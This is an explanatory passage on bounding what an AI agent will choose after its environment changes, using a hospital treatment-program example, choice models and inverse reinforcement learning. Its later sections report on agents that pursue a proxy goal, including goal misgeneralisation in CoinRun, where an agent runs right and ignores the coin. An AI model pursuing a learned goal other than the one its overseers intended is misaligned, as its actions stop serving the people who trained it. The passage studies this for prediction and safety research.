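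The first medical case shows how much a prior can add. The second drug changes the blood pressure of 600 of the 1,000 patients, and the hospital can't tell from the records how many of them the program expects each treatment to help. Suppose it assumes that the two numbers are independent and that each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 600. The program chooses d1 unless it expects d0 to help at least 200 more of these patients than d1, which has a probability of 2/9. The hospital can therefore predict d1 with 78% probability.

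But if the hospital thinks that d1 helps at most half of these patients and d0 helps at least half, and treats every value in those ranges as equally likely, the same calculation gives d1 a probability of only 22%. The hospital can't tell which prior is better from the old clinic's records, however many it has.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this dependence on the prior by reporting the full range of answers, which they call a 100% credible interval. With more data, this interval approaches the tight bound for any prior that gives some probability to every possible answer. An interval that leaves out the least likely 5% would still depend on the prior. Saporta (2026), in *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes*, accepts the dependence and derives probabilistic bounds for different levels of confidence. The method also covers continuous outcomes and several outcomes at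 once.

### Learning the prior from other agents

The hospital could also base its prior on experience with similar programs. If it has watched 50 of them move to clinics with the second drug, it has some evidence about what the next one will do. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) is an early version of this idea. It trains a neural network on the behaviour of many artificial agents moving around small grids with walls and objects. The network learns what agents are generally like, then uses a few observations of a new agent to predict its behaviour.

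In the simplest experiment, the agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. Agents in some populations nearly always repeated the same move, while those in others varied their moves more. An observer trained on 1,000 agents from one population predicted the moves of new agents from that population almost as well as the best possible statistical method. In other experiments, the agents pursued objects they valued differently, and the observer learned to infer each agent's preferences from its past movements. It also learned that agents with a limited view can have false beliefs about where things are.

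This approach doesn't assume that agents maximise expected utility or have correct beliefs about their environment. Its predictions depend on how closely the new agent resembles the agents used for training. The observers in the first experiment predicted agents from their own population better than agents from other populations. A hospital that had learned from 50 similar programs could be badly wrong about one trained differently, and the old clinic's records might not show the difference.

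## From preferences to probabilities of action

The bounds so far are on how strongly the program prefers one treatment to another. A hospital that has to stock drugs or guard against a dangerous treatment also needs to know how often the program will use each treatment. That frequency depends on how the program turns preferences into choices, so the same bounds can lead to quite different predictions.

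### Agents that always pick the best option

In the second medical case, the gap between d1 and d0 is at least 0.2, so a program that always picks the treatment it rates highest will give d1 with probability 1. In the first medical case, the gap can be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. The program always gives d1 if its gap is positive and never gives it if the gap is negative. If the gap is zero, it can split patients between the treatments in any proportion, so the probability of d1 can be any number from 0 to 1.

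The same holds for any number of decisions. A decision that the observer can exclude has probability 0, and if the agent is strongly predictable, the remaining decision has probability 1. Otherwise, each decision that the observer can't exclude may have any probability from 0 to 1.

The hospital can still combine predictions for separate contexts into a figure for the whole clinic. In the earlier example with headaches, the hospital could exclude d0 only for patients without headaches. The 70% of patients who had healthy blood pressure and no headaches in the old clinic will still have no headaches in the new one, so the program will give them d1. The hospital can't predict what the other 30% will get, but it knows that between 70% and 100% of all patients will receive d1.

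### Agents that miss small differences

Real agents may not notice, or may not act on, a tiny difference in expected utility. Bellot and colleagues allow for this with a constant λ, which is how much better an alternative has to be before the agent reliably rejects a decision. Their Corollary 2 states that the observer can exclude d* under do(z) if and only if

L(d) − U(d*) > λ for some other decision d

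In the second medical case, the left side is 0.2 for d1 over d0, so the hospital can exclude d0 as long as λ is below 0.2. If λ is 0.2 or above, the hospital can't predict the program's choice, because in one valid model the gap is too small for the program to act on, and the program might give either treatment to any share of patients.

A larger λ also means that the records have to show a larger difference. If there is no context and the treatments don't influence blood pressure, the recorded difference in success rates among patients with Z = z must exceed

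(1 − P(z) + λ) / P(z)

With P(z) = 0.8, the required difference rises from 0.25 when λ is 0 to 0.375 when λ is 0.1. Since success rates can't differ by more than 1, the hospital can exclude a treatment only if P(z) is above (1 + λ)/2.

The hospital also needs to find λ, and the program's ordinary choices may not be enough to do so. In the second medical case, d1 worked for about 87% of all patients in the old clinic and d0 for about 47%. A program that reliably chose d1 there responds to a difference of 0.4, but its λ could still be 0.3. To establish that λ is below 0.2, the hospital would have to find a situation where the program reliably picked the better of two treatments whose success rates differed by less than 0.2.

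With three or more decisions, small differences can add up to a difference the agent notices. If λ is 0.2 and the expected utilities are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, the agent doesn't distinguish the middle decision from either of the others. But it notices the difference of 0.3 between the best and the worst, so it rejects only the worst.

### Agents that usually pick the better option

With a fixed threshold, a gap just below λ has no reliable effect and a gap just above it settles the choice. Economists more often assume that the probability of a choice rises smoothly with its advantage. Under the logit rule, an agent choosing between two treatments picks d1 with probability

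P(d1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here Δ is the preference gap for d1 over d0, and β is the agent's sensitivity to it. If β is 0, the agent ignores utility and picks each treatment half the time. As β grows, the agent gets closer to always picking the best option.

Bellot and colleagues don't consider this rule, but their bounds extend to it. When β is positive, the probability of d1 rises with the gap Δ, so applying the rule to the lower and upper bounds on the gap gives the corresponding bounds on the probability. These are tight whenever the bounds on the gap are. For β = 5 and a gap of 0.2, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73.

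| Sensitivity β | Probability of d1, first medical case | Probability of d1, second medical case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.12 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

The intervals for β = 1 are short only because the program's beliefs barely affect its choices. At β = 5, the hospital learns a little even in the first medical case, where it can expect at least 12% of patients to receive d1.

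In the second medical case, however, the hospital can no longer rule out d0. A strict maximiser never gives d0, but a logit program with β = 5 gives it to between 5% and 27% of patients. If d0 is dangerous, the hospital can only limit how often the program gives it. To be sure that fewer than 1% of patients receive d0, given a gap of at least 0.2, the hospital would need a program with a β of about 23 or more.

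With more than two decisions, the probability of each is e^(βu), where u is its expected utility, divided by the sum of e^(βu) over all decisions. In the earlier history where a strict maximiser would always choose d2, the expected utility was 0.80 to 1.00 for d2, 0.40 to 0.60 for d0 and 0.48 to 0.68 for d1. A logit program with β = 5 chooses d2 between 52% and 89% of the time, because it also gives each of the two worse treatments to some patients.

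The hospital can estimate β if it knows the old clinic's success rates and the share of patients who received each treatment. In the second medical case, the clinic's success rates differed by 0.4, so a program with β = 5 would have given d1 to about 88% of patients. A logit program also gives every treatment some of the time, so its records meet the condition for Lemma 1 without a separate period of exploration.

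These sharper predictions are valid only if the choice rule also holds in the new environment. Engineers might switch off a program's random exploration when they move it to the new clinic, which would turn it into a strict maximiser. An unfamiliar situation might also make its choices more erratic. If β fell from 5 to 1, the probability of d1 in the second medical case would be between 55% and 65%, well outside the range the hospital had predicted. The hospital can't rule out such a change using records from the old clinic.

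The exact shape of the rule is another assumption. If the hospital knows only that the program picks the better treatment at least half the time, it can predict that the probability of d1 is between 0.5 and 1 in the second medical case, but it can predict nothing in the first. *Robust Counterfactual Analysis for Nonlinear Panel Data Models* similarly avoids assuming a specific distribution for the random part of people's choices in consumer data, and derives sharp bounds on predictions such as the market shares of cracker brands at different prices.

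### Predicting choices when tastes are unknown

The logit rule is a random utility model. In these models, each choice maximises utility, but the utilities vary from person to person or from one occasion to the next. An observer who sees 70% of people choose tea over coffee concludes that 70% prefer tea. Adding independent random amounts with a particular distribution to the options' utilities gives the logit rule. Economists have also asked what they can predict without assuming any distribution.

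*Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities* (Manski, 2007) gives a general method for predicting what people would choose from a new set of options. It uses their recorded choices to narrow down how common each type of person is, then works out what each type would choose. In one application, the only assumption is that people have strict preferences, meaning that nobody is indifferent between two options.

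For example, suppose that 70% of people choose a when offered a or b, and 60% choose b when offered b or c. If people are then offered all three for the first time, at most 70% will pick a, because anyone who does must also prefer a to b. At least 30% will pick a, because the 70% who prefer a to b and the 60% who prefer b to c must overlap by at least 30% of people, all of whom rank a first.

Both limits are tight. There are six ways to rank three options, and the table gives two distributions of tastes that fit the record:

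| Ranking, best first | Share of people when fewest pick a | Share of people when most pick a |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0.4 |
| c, a, b | 0.4 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0 |
| **Share who pick a from all three** | **0.3** | **0.7** |

The two populations differ only in the 40% who rank b last. The record contains no choices between a and c, so it doesn't show whether these people prefer a or c.

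The logit rule would replace this interval with a single number. It assumes that the odds between any two options don't depend on what else is on offer, so a, b and c would have shares in the ratio 7 : 3 : 2, and 58% of people would pick a. This figure is inside the interval, but its precision comes from that assumption rather than from the record.

More data can also shorten the interval. If 80% of people choose a over c, at least 50% will pick a from all three, and the upper limit stays at 70%. But if only 20% choose a over c, no distribution of rankings fits the data, because at least 30% of people rank the options a, b, c and so prefer a to c. The observer would then know that the assumption of strict, stable preferences is wrong.

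Manski's other application also assumes that utility is linear in an option's attributes, but leaves the distribution of tastes open. This can be a strong restriction. If a, b and c are drinks that differ only in sugar, with b in the middle, each person prefers either more sugar or less. The only possible rankings are therefore (a, b, c) and (c, b, a), so the share who prefer a to b must equal the share who prefer b to c. The recorded shares of 70% and 60% would contradict the assumption.

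Even records of choices from every possible set may not reveal how common each ranking is. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, showed that this problem arises whenever there are four or more options. In one population, for instance, half the people rank the options a, b, c, d and half rank them b, a, d, c. In a second, half rank them a, b, d, c and half rank them b, a, c, d. Both populations produce the same choice shares from every set of options, but half the people in the first prefer both a to b and c to d, while nobody in the second does.

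Following the same people through several choices would distinguish the two populations. This is easy with a single program, as long as its preferences are stable. If they change at random between choices, observing the program repeatedly is like surveying different people each time.

Manzini (2026) studies hidden types who may choose in boundedly rational ways, for example because their attention is limited. An analyst who sees only the choices of the whole population can identify the types if and only if they behave differently enough from each other.

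### From lists of options to prices

Shoppers usually choose quantities, and a price change alters which combinations they can afford. Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, derived tight bounds for this setting. They assume that everyone maximises some utility function but place no substantive limit on how tastes vary.

For example, suppose each shopper spends £12 on food and fuel. A unit of food costs £1 and a unit of fuel costs £2, and 70% of shoppers buy more than 4 units of fuel. The prices then swap, so that food costs £2 and fuel £1. The shoppers who bought more than 4 units of fuel could now buy the same combination for less than £12. If one of them bought more than 4 units of food at the new prices, that combination would also have cost less than £12 at the old prices. The shopper would have turned down each combination in favour of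 the other, which is impossible if shoppers have fixed utility functions and always want to spend their whole budget.

So at most 30% of shoppers will buy more than 4 units of food at the new prices. Nobody can afford more than 6 units, so the average is at most 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 units, compared with an upper bound of 6 without the record.

Kitamura and Stoye generalise this argument by cutting each budget line wherever it crosses another. All the points on one of the resulting pieces have the same implications for preferences, so the number of types is finite even though the number of possible utility functions isn't. Let A be a table of zeros and ones that shows which piece of each budget each rational type chooses, let ν be the list of how common the types are, and let π be the list of choice probabilities. The types fit the data if

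Aν = π

The observer knows the part of π that belongs to the old budgets. A linear programme then finds the smallest and largest values that a quantity such as average demand could take at the new prices. This resembles the search over patient types in the first medical case, but with types of shopper. Kitamura and Stoye credit Manski with the same result for finite lists of options.

### When the observer doesn't know what people know

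Two people with identical tastes can choose differently because one knows more than the other, but random utility models attribute differences in behaviour to taste. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, treat people's information as the unknown. They assume that the analyst knows the payoff of each action in each state of the world, and that people's information stays the same when the payoffs change.

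One of their examples concerns workers who decide whether to take a job without being sure how well it will suit them. Each gains 1 if the job suits them, loses 1 if it doesn't, and gets 0 by staying out. Suppose the record covers 1,000 workers and shows, even for those who stayed out, whether the job would have suited them:

| Decision | Job suits them | Job doesn't suit them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the job | 375 | 125 |
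| Stays out | 125 | 375 |

A subsidy now adds 0.6 to the payoff of taking the job. A worker gains on average from taking it if the chance that the job suits them is above 20%. Everyone who took the job before must have thought the chance was at least 50%, so they will all take it again.

Among the 500 who stayed out, the average chance was 25%, but the record doesn't include how much each of them knew. If they all knew only the average, they will all take the job. Alternatively, about 83 may have had a 50% chance and the other 417 a 20% chance. The 417 would gain nothing on average from the subsidised job and might stay out. The number who take the job can therefore be anything from 583 to 1,000.

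Bergemann and colleagues find such bounds by supposing that each worker makes both decisions at once, with and without the subsidy, using the same information. There are eight combinations of old decision, new decision and true suitability. Their totals must match the record, and no worker may have a reason to change either decision, given what the pair of decisions implies about their chances. These conditions are all linear, so a linear programme again finds the bounds, even though workers' information could take infinitely many forms.

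If the analyst can't tell whether the job would have suited those who stayed out, the lower limit falls to 500, because they may all have known it wouldn't suit them. If people can also learn or forget things before the subsidy arrives, the limit falls further. As few as 375 workers might take the job if the analyst has the full record but there is no restriction on how information changes.

When several agents affect one another's payoffs, the prediction can be uncertain even if nothing changes. Bergemann and colleagues show this with two firms that decide whether to enter a market. The firms' total profit can differ under the same payoffs, because more than one pattern of entry can leave neither firm with a reason to change its own decision.

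### Tastes, information and causal beliefs

All three approaches start from every possible explanation of the recorded behaviour and work out what each one implies for a new choice. They differ in what they treat as unknown and what they assume will carry over.

| Approach | Main unknown | What must stay the same | Records that narrow the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski; Kitamura and Stoye | Tastes | How common each taste is | Choices from other sets of options or at other prices |
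| Bergemann and colleagues | Information | What people know and how common each state is | Choices under other payoffs |
| Bellot and colleagues | Causal model | The utility, and everything in the world model that the shift doesn't affect | Decisions in other environments |

A hospital that used only a theory of tastes would learn nothing about how the program will choose in the new clinic. In that theory, d1 with the second drug is a different option from d1 without it, and the program has never had to choose between d1 and d0 with the second drug, so the probability of d1 could be anything from 0 to 1 in both medical cases. Bellot and colleagues can predict the choice in the second medical case because, in their framework, most of the old results still apply in the new clinic.

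Bergemann and colleagues' method doesn't solve the hospital's problem either, because the analyst must know the payoff of every action in every state after the change. But it can handle inputs the observer never saw. If the hospital's log leaves out how ill each patient was, Lemma 1 fails, whereas this method would treat the program's knowledge of the illness as another unknown to bound.

A program may have an unfamiliar goal, hidden inputs and mistaken causal beliefs all at once. Leaving more of these unspecified can only widen the range of predictions, and eventually the record of past behaviour stops being useful. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if payoffs, information and the distribution of states can all change without limit, past behaviour has no connection to the new choice.

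## When the agent's beliefs or goals differ from the record

The bounds so far assume that the program is exactly right about the effects of its treatments in the old clinic and that it maximises the utility in the hospital's records. A real program may be slightly wrong about those effects and may have learned a slightly different goal. Bellot and colleagues extend their bounds to both cases. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied what an observer can infer about a goal that the record doesn't contain.

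### Mistaken beliefs

Bellot and colleagues call an agent approximately grounded if, for every decision d, its beliefs P̂_d are within distance δ of the observed probabilities P_d. The observer chooses how to measure distance, and a common choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. If δ is 0.1 and 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure, the program may believe the share is as low as 30% or as high as 50%.

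The observer finds the smallest preference gap for d over d* by computing the bound in Theorem 1 for every belief within δ of the record and taking the lowest result. If this gap is above zero, the agent will not choose d* (Corollary 1).

In the medical cases, the smallest gap for d1 over d0 is

P̂_d1(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P̂_d0(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1

In the first medical case, the recorded probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so the smallest gap is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The limit δ applies to each treatment separately, so with δ = 0.1 both probabilities can be 0.1 lower in the program's beliefs. The smallest gap is then 0.3 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.6. For d0 over d1, the recorded probabilities are 0.2 and 0. Only the first can fall, to 0.1, so the smallest gap goes from −0.8 to −0.9.

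The next table shows beliefs that produce the gap of −0.6, as numbers of patients out of 1,000.

| Blood pressure and outcome | d1, record | d1, belief | d0, record | d0, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, does well | 400 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Healthy, does badly | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Unhealthy, does well | 200 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Unhealthy, does badly | 400 | 400 | 400 | 500 |

This program believes that only 300 patients have healthy blood pressure, when the true number is 400. In the new clinic, it may therefore expect as few as 300 successes from d1 and as many as 200 + 700 = 900 from d0. But it correctly believes that the overall success rates in the old clinic are 60% for d1 and 40% for d0. It makes the same choices there as a program with perfect beliefs, so the hospital can't detect the error by watching it there.

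The hospital therefore has to get δ from a source other than the program's choices. Bellot and colleagues say only that δ and the distance measure should reflect errors that are reasonable for the agent and the problem.

In the second medical case, the smallest gap for d1 over d0 is 0.2 − 2δ, so the hospital can exclude d0 only if δ is below 0.1. The hospital could also set a different limit for each treatment, since a competent program has usually given the better treatment far more often and its beliefs about that treatment should be more accurate. With limits of 0.02 for d1 and 0.15 for d0, the smallest gap is 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.15 = 0.03, so the hospital can still exclude d0.

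Small groups of patients are more sensitive to such errors. In the earlier example, 12% of patients are over 70, and 10% are over 70 with healthy blood pressure. If d1 works for all of that 10% and d0 for half of them, the smallest gap for patients over 70 is 0.25 under exact grounding. With errors, it is

0.25 − 2δ/0.12

The hospital can exclude d0 for these patients only if δ is below 0.015. Total variation limits the error across all patients, and in the worst case the whole error falls on this group. With a limit of 0.1, the program could be wrong about every patient over 70 with healthy blood pressure.

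### Why random sampling misses the worst case

Bellot and colleagues report −0.55 and −0.88 for the first medical case with δ = 0.1, where the exact values are −0.6 and −0.9. They estimated the minimum by drawing random sets of beliefs close to the recorded probabilities, discarding those too far away and taking the smallest gap among the rest. A draw gives −0.6 only if the beliefs about both treatments are as far from the record as δ allows and both errors fall entirely on the outcomes in the formula. Random draws can get close to this combination but almost never hit it.

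As with the earlier sampling methods, the computed range is too narrow, and this can change a prediction. In the second medical case with δ = 0.1, the exact smallest gap is 0, so the program might give d0. If sampling missed the minimum by 0.05, as it did in the first case, the computed gap would be 0.05 and the hospital would wrongly exclude d0.

A linear programme, like the earlier one over patient types, finds the exact minimum of the gap. The unknowns are the eight believed probabilities, four for each treatment. They can't be negative, each set of four must add up to 1, and within each set the increases above the record can total at most δ. These conditions and the gap are all linear. If the program sees a context, the bounds L(d) and U(d*) are ratios of linear expressions, and a standard change of variables lets us find the lowest L(d) and the highest U(d*) with a separate linear programme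 for each.

### When the agent pursues a proxy

A program may also have learned to maximise something other than the recorded utility. Suppose the hospital trained it on a blood test, with Y = 1 for a good result, but the program maximises its own measure of the patient's health, Y*. Bellot and colleagues call this approximate inner alignment. Inner alignment means that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained on. If the hospital knows nothing about how Y* relates to Y, the preference gap can be anything from −1 to 1.

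Bellot and colleagues consider the case where the program usually agrees with a good test result:

P_d(Y* = 1 | Y = 1, Z = z) ≥ α for every decision d

They also take the program's beliefs about Y* to be correct in the old clinic. Among patients with healthy blood pressure, d1 then achieves the program's goal for at least a share α of its recorded successes. But d0 might achieve it for all of them, including those with bad test results. The smallest gap for d1 over d0 is therefore at least

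α · P_d1(Z = z, Y = 1) − 1

With α = 0.9, the bound in the first medical case is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. The bound for d0 over d1 is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

This assumption can never rule out a decision, whatever the history, because α and the probability are both at most 1, so the bound is at most 0. The assumption covers only good test results, so a program that counts every patient as doing well satisfies it perfectly, and that program rates all treatments equally.

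The hospital can exclude a treatment if it also assumes that the program usually agrees with bad results:

P_d(Y* = 1 | Y = 0, Z = z) ≤ ε for every decision d

At most a share ε of the recorded failures of d0 can now count as successes for the program. The bound becomes

α · P_d1(Z = z, Y = 1) + (1 − ε) · P_d0(Z = z, Y = 0) − 1

In the second medical case with α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, 800 of 1,000 patients had healthy blood pressure in the old clinic, and d1 worked for all of them. At least 720 of these successes also count as successes for the program. For d0, the record has 400 successes and 400 failures among the same 800 patients. The program may count all 400 successes, up to 40 of the failures, and all 200 patients whose blood pressure the second drug changes, which is at most 640 in total. The success rate for d1 therefore exceeds that for d0 by at least (720 − 640)/1,000 = 0.08, so the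 program will not choose d0.

The table shows how this bound depends on the rate of agreement, when the rate is the same for good and bad results.

| Rate of agreement between Y* and Y | Smallest gap, first medical case | Smallest gap, second medical case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | −0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | −0.46 | 0.08 |
| 0.85 | −0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | −0.52 | −0.04 |

The hospital can exclude d0 in the second case as long as the rate is above five sixths, or about 83%. If the program's beliefs about the test results may also be wrong, the hospital can exclude d0 at 90% agreement only if δ is below about 0.04.

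The rate must hold separately for good and bad results among patients with healthy blood pressure. An overall rate of 90% for each treatment is a weaker condition, because the 100 disagreements out of 1,000 could all be among the patients who most affect the comparison. The program might then count only 700 successes for d1 and as many as 400 + 100 + 200 = 700 for d0. The smallest possible gap between the treatments is therefore 0, the same as for mistaken beliefs with δ = 0.1.

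The hospital needs to know how Y* relates to Y in the old clinic, but it has no record of Y*. It doesn't need to know this for the new clinic, because the relation stays the same for patients who already had healthy blood pressure, and for everyone else the bound already allows Y* to take any value.

### Choosing among candidate goals

The problem is easier if the hospital can list the goals the program might have and has recorded all of them. Suppose the program may be maximising recovery, freedom from side effects or some weighted average of the two. In the second medical case, the smallest gap for recovery is 0.2. Suppose also that 90% of patients with healthy blood pressure have no side effects on d1 and 30% have none on d0. For freedom from side effects, the lowest value of d1 is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the highest value of d0 is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.44, so the smallest gap is 0.28.

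For a weighted average of the two goals, the smallest gap is the same weighted average of 0.2 and 0.28, because recorded averages combine the same way the goals do. This gap is at least 0.2 for any weights, so the hospital can exclude d0 without knowing which goal the program has. If d0 caused fewer side effects than d1, the two goals would conflict, and the hospital might not be able to exclude either treatment.

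### Inferring the goal from behaviour

An observer who has no list of goals can use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer the goal from the agent's choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) first describes all the goals that would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal, then gives three methods for picking one.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The probabilities of the new states, called the dynamics, depend only on s and a. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before, for some γ between 0 and 1. The observer knows the dynamics and the agent's behaviour but not the reward.

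Many rewards fit any behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, and doubling all the rewards changes no choice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible for several types of data, assuming unlimited records. Four of their results are:

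| What the observer knows | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that can change without altering which actions are optimal |
| How often an agent following a logit rule takes each action in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution, both explained below |
| The optimal actions, but only in states that an optimal agent visits | As in the first row, and almost everything about the other states |
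| Noisy comparisons of every two possible sequences of steps | Only the rewards for steps that can't occur in that environment |

A logit agent's choices reveal more than a perfect maximiser's because a logit agent makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more utility. If a maximising program always gives d1, the hospital learns only that the program rates d1 at least as highly as d0. If the program is logit with a known β, the hospital can calculate the difference between the two ratings from the share of patients who receive d1.

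The third row is the same problem as estimating the effect of a treatment that the program never gives. If an optimal agent never enters a state, the rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they don't make entering it worthwhile.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward to

R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, the program might receive a bonus whenever a patient enters a ward and lose an equivalent amount when the patient leaves. Over a full sequence of steps, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the first state, which the agent can't affect. The additions therefore don't change the agent's choices in any environment, so this ambiguity doesn't affect predictions.

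### Why rewards that agree in one clinic can disagree in another

Redistribution is more serious. It moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. That average depends on how likely each result is, so two rewards with the same average in one environment can have different averages in another.

Suppose each patient receives one treatment and then leaves. In the old clinic, half the patients on d1 end up well and half end up unwell. Patients on d0 always end up in a stable condition, which is worth 0.4. Two rewards fit the program's choices equally well:

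| | Well after d1 | Unwell after d1 | Average for d1, old clinic (50% well) | Average for d1, new clinic (90% well) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reward B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In the old clinic, the program prefers d1 to d0 by 0.1 with either reward, so we can't tell which reward a logit agent has even from how often it makes each choice. In the new clinic, the program prefers d1 with reward A but d0 with reward B. Reward B is perverse because it rewards the program when patients stay ill, but it fits the choices in the old clinic as well as reward A does.

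Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this (Theorem 4.2). For any true reward and any two environments, we can choose any average reward in the second environment for each state and action where the dynamics differ. Some other reward function will produce those averages and still match the true reward's average for every action in the first environment. Under a reward learned in a simulator, any behavior may therefore look best in the real world, even if the simulator differs only slightly from it.

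Because the theorem allows rewards of any size, it may overstate the effect of small changes. Suppose 51% of patients on d1 end up well in the new clinic. For d1 to average 0 there and 0.5 in the old clinic, a well patient would have to be worth −24.5 and an unwell one 25.5. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, as utilities do for Bellot and colleagues, the average for d1 stays between 0.49 and 0.51 and the program keeps choosing d1. In this example, the hospital can predict that the program will choose d1 whenever the share of patients who end up well is at least 50% and below 60%.

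The theorem also requires the reward to depend on the new state s′. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, and for a logit agent only potential shaping remains. This would be a strange assumption for a hospital, because the program's reward would then depend on which treatment it gives but not on whether the patient recovers.

Skalse and colleagues compare how ambiguous the data leave the reward with how much ambiguity is acceptable for a particular use of it. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same choice, the observer doesn't need to know which reward is correct. Strong predictability applies the same idea to world models.

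### Watching the agent in several environments

The hospital can easily distinguish rewards A and B once it has seen the program in a clinic where 90% of patients on d1 end up well. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh describe this type of solution in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They separate representational ambiguity, such as the scale of the reward, which no experiment could remove, from experimental ambiguity, which exists only because the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in the right situation. An observer can eliminate the experimental ambiguity by choosing the right environments, and in one of the settings they study, a small number is enough.

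To see how this works, let x be the reward when a patient on d1 ends up well and y the reward when the patient ends up unwell. If a share p of patients end up well, the gap between d1 and d0 is

0.1 + (p − 0.5) · (x − y)

In the old clinic, p is 0.5, so the choices there carry no information about x − y. In a clinic with p = 0.9, the gap is 0.1 + 0.4(x − y). A hospital that can estimate this gap from a logit program's choices can solve for x − y and then predict the program's choice for any other value of p.

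The second environment has to differ enough from the first for the estimate of x − y to be reliable. With p = 0.51, an error of 0.01 in the estimated gap changes the estimate by 1, the whole difference between reward A and a reward that doesn't depend on whether the patient recovers. With p = 0.9, the same error changes it by 0.025.

*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a general result of this kind for agents whose objective includes a bonus for varied choices. This bonus, called entropy regularisation, leads to a version of the logit rule. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing the agent act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors γ. The constant doesn't matter in the medical example because it adds the same amount to the reward for every result.

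More recently, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies which environments to collect expert demonstrations in, because demonstrations are hard to obtain and the observer can often choose only from a fixed set of environments. A reward learned in one environment carries over to another only if behaviour in the two provides sufficiently similar information about the reward. The paper presents algorithms that choose the environment for each new demonstration, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need. Its authors believe these are the first such algorithms with guarantees of this kind.

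All of these methods depend on a correct model of how the agent turns rewards into choices. *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that for people, this model will always be somewhat wrong in practice, and analyses which conclusions still hold despite the error. In the medical example, a wrong value of β does little harm if the program's true sensitivity is the same in both clinics, because the error only rescales the rewards. But if the program's choices are more erratic in the second clinic, the hospital will mistake the extra noise for a weaker preference.

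The methods also usually assume that the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. Suppose the hospital sees the program switch to d0 in the clinic where 90% of patients on d1 end up well. The program may have reward B, or it may have reward A and wrongly believe that only 10% of patients on d1 end up well there. The hospital can't tell which is true from the choice alone.

### An agent that learned the wrong goal

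Training can produce this ambiguity even when the engineers specify the reward correctly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They define this as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent was a neural network that saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

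When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour on every training level, and the agent had learned something closer to "go right".

Its goal might also have been to reach the wall. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But training also used a second network, the critic, which estimates the reward still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, and whether a coin was present made no significant difference. An observer who inferred the goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stay at the wall.

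Agents in other games learned different kinds of mistaken goal. The researchers trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, which each required a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though it needed only half the keys.

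More varied training helped. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun agent missed it much less often. Variation helped less in the maze games. The researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

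Langosco and colleagues compare their result to Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity. In both cases, two goals match in every situation so far but differ in a later one. This ambiguity affects which goal the agent learns during training and which goal an observer later infers from the agent's behaviour.

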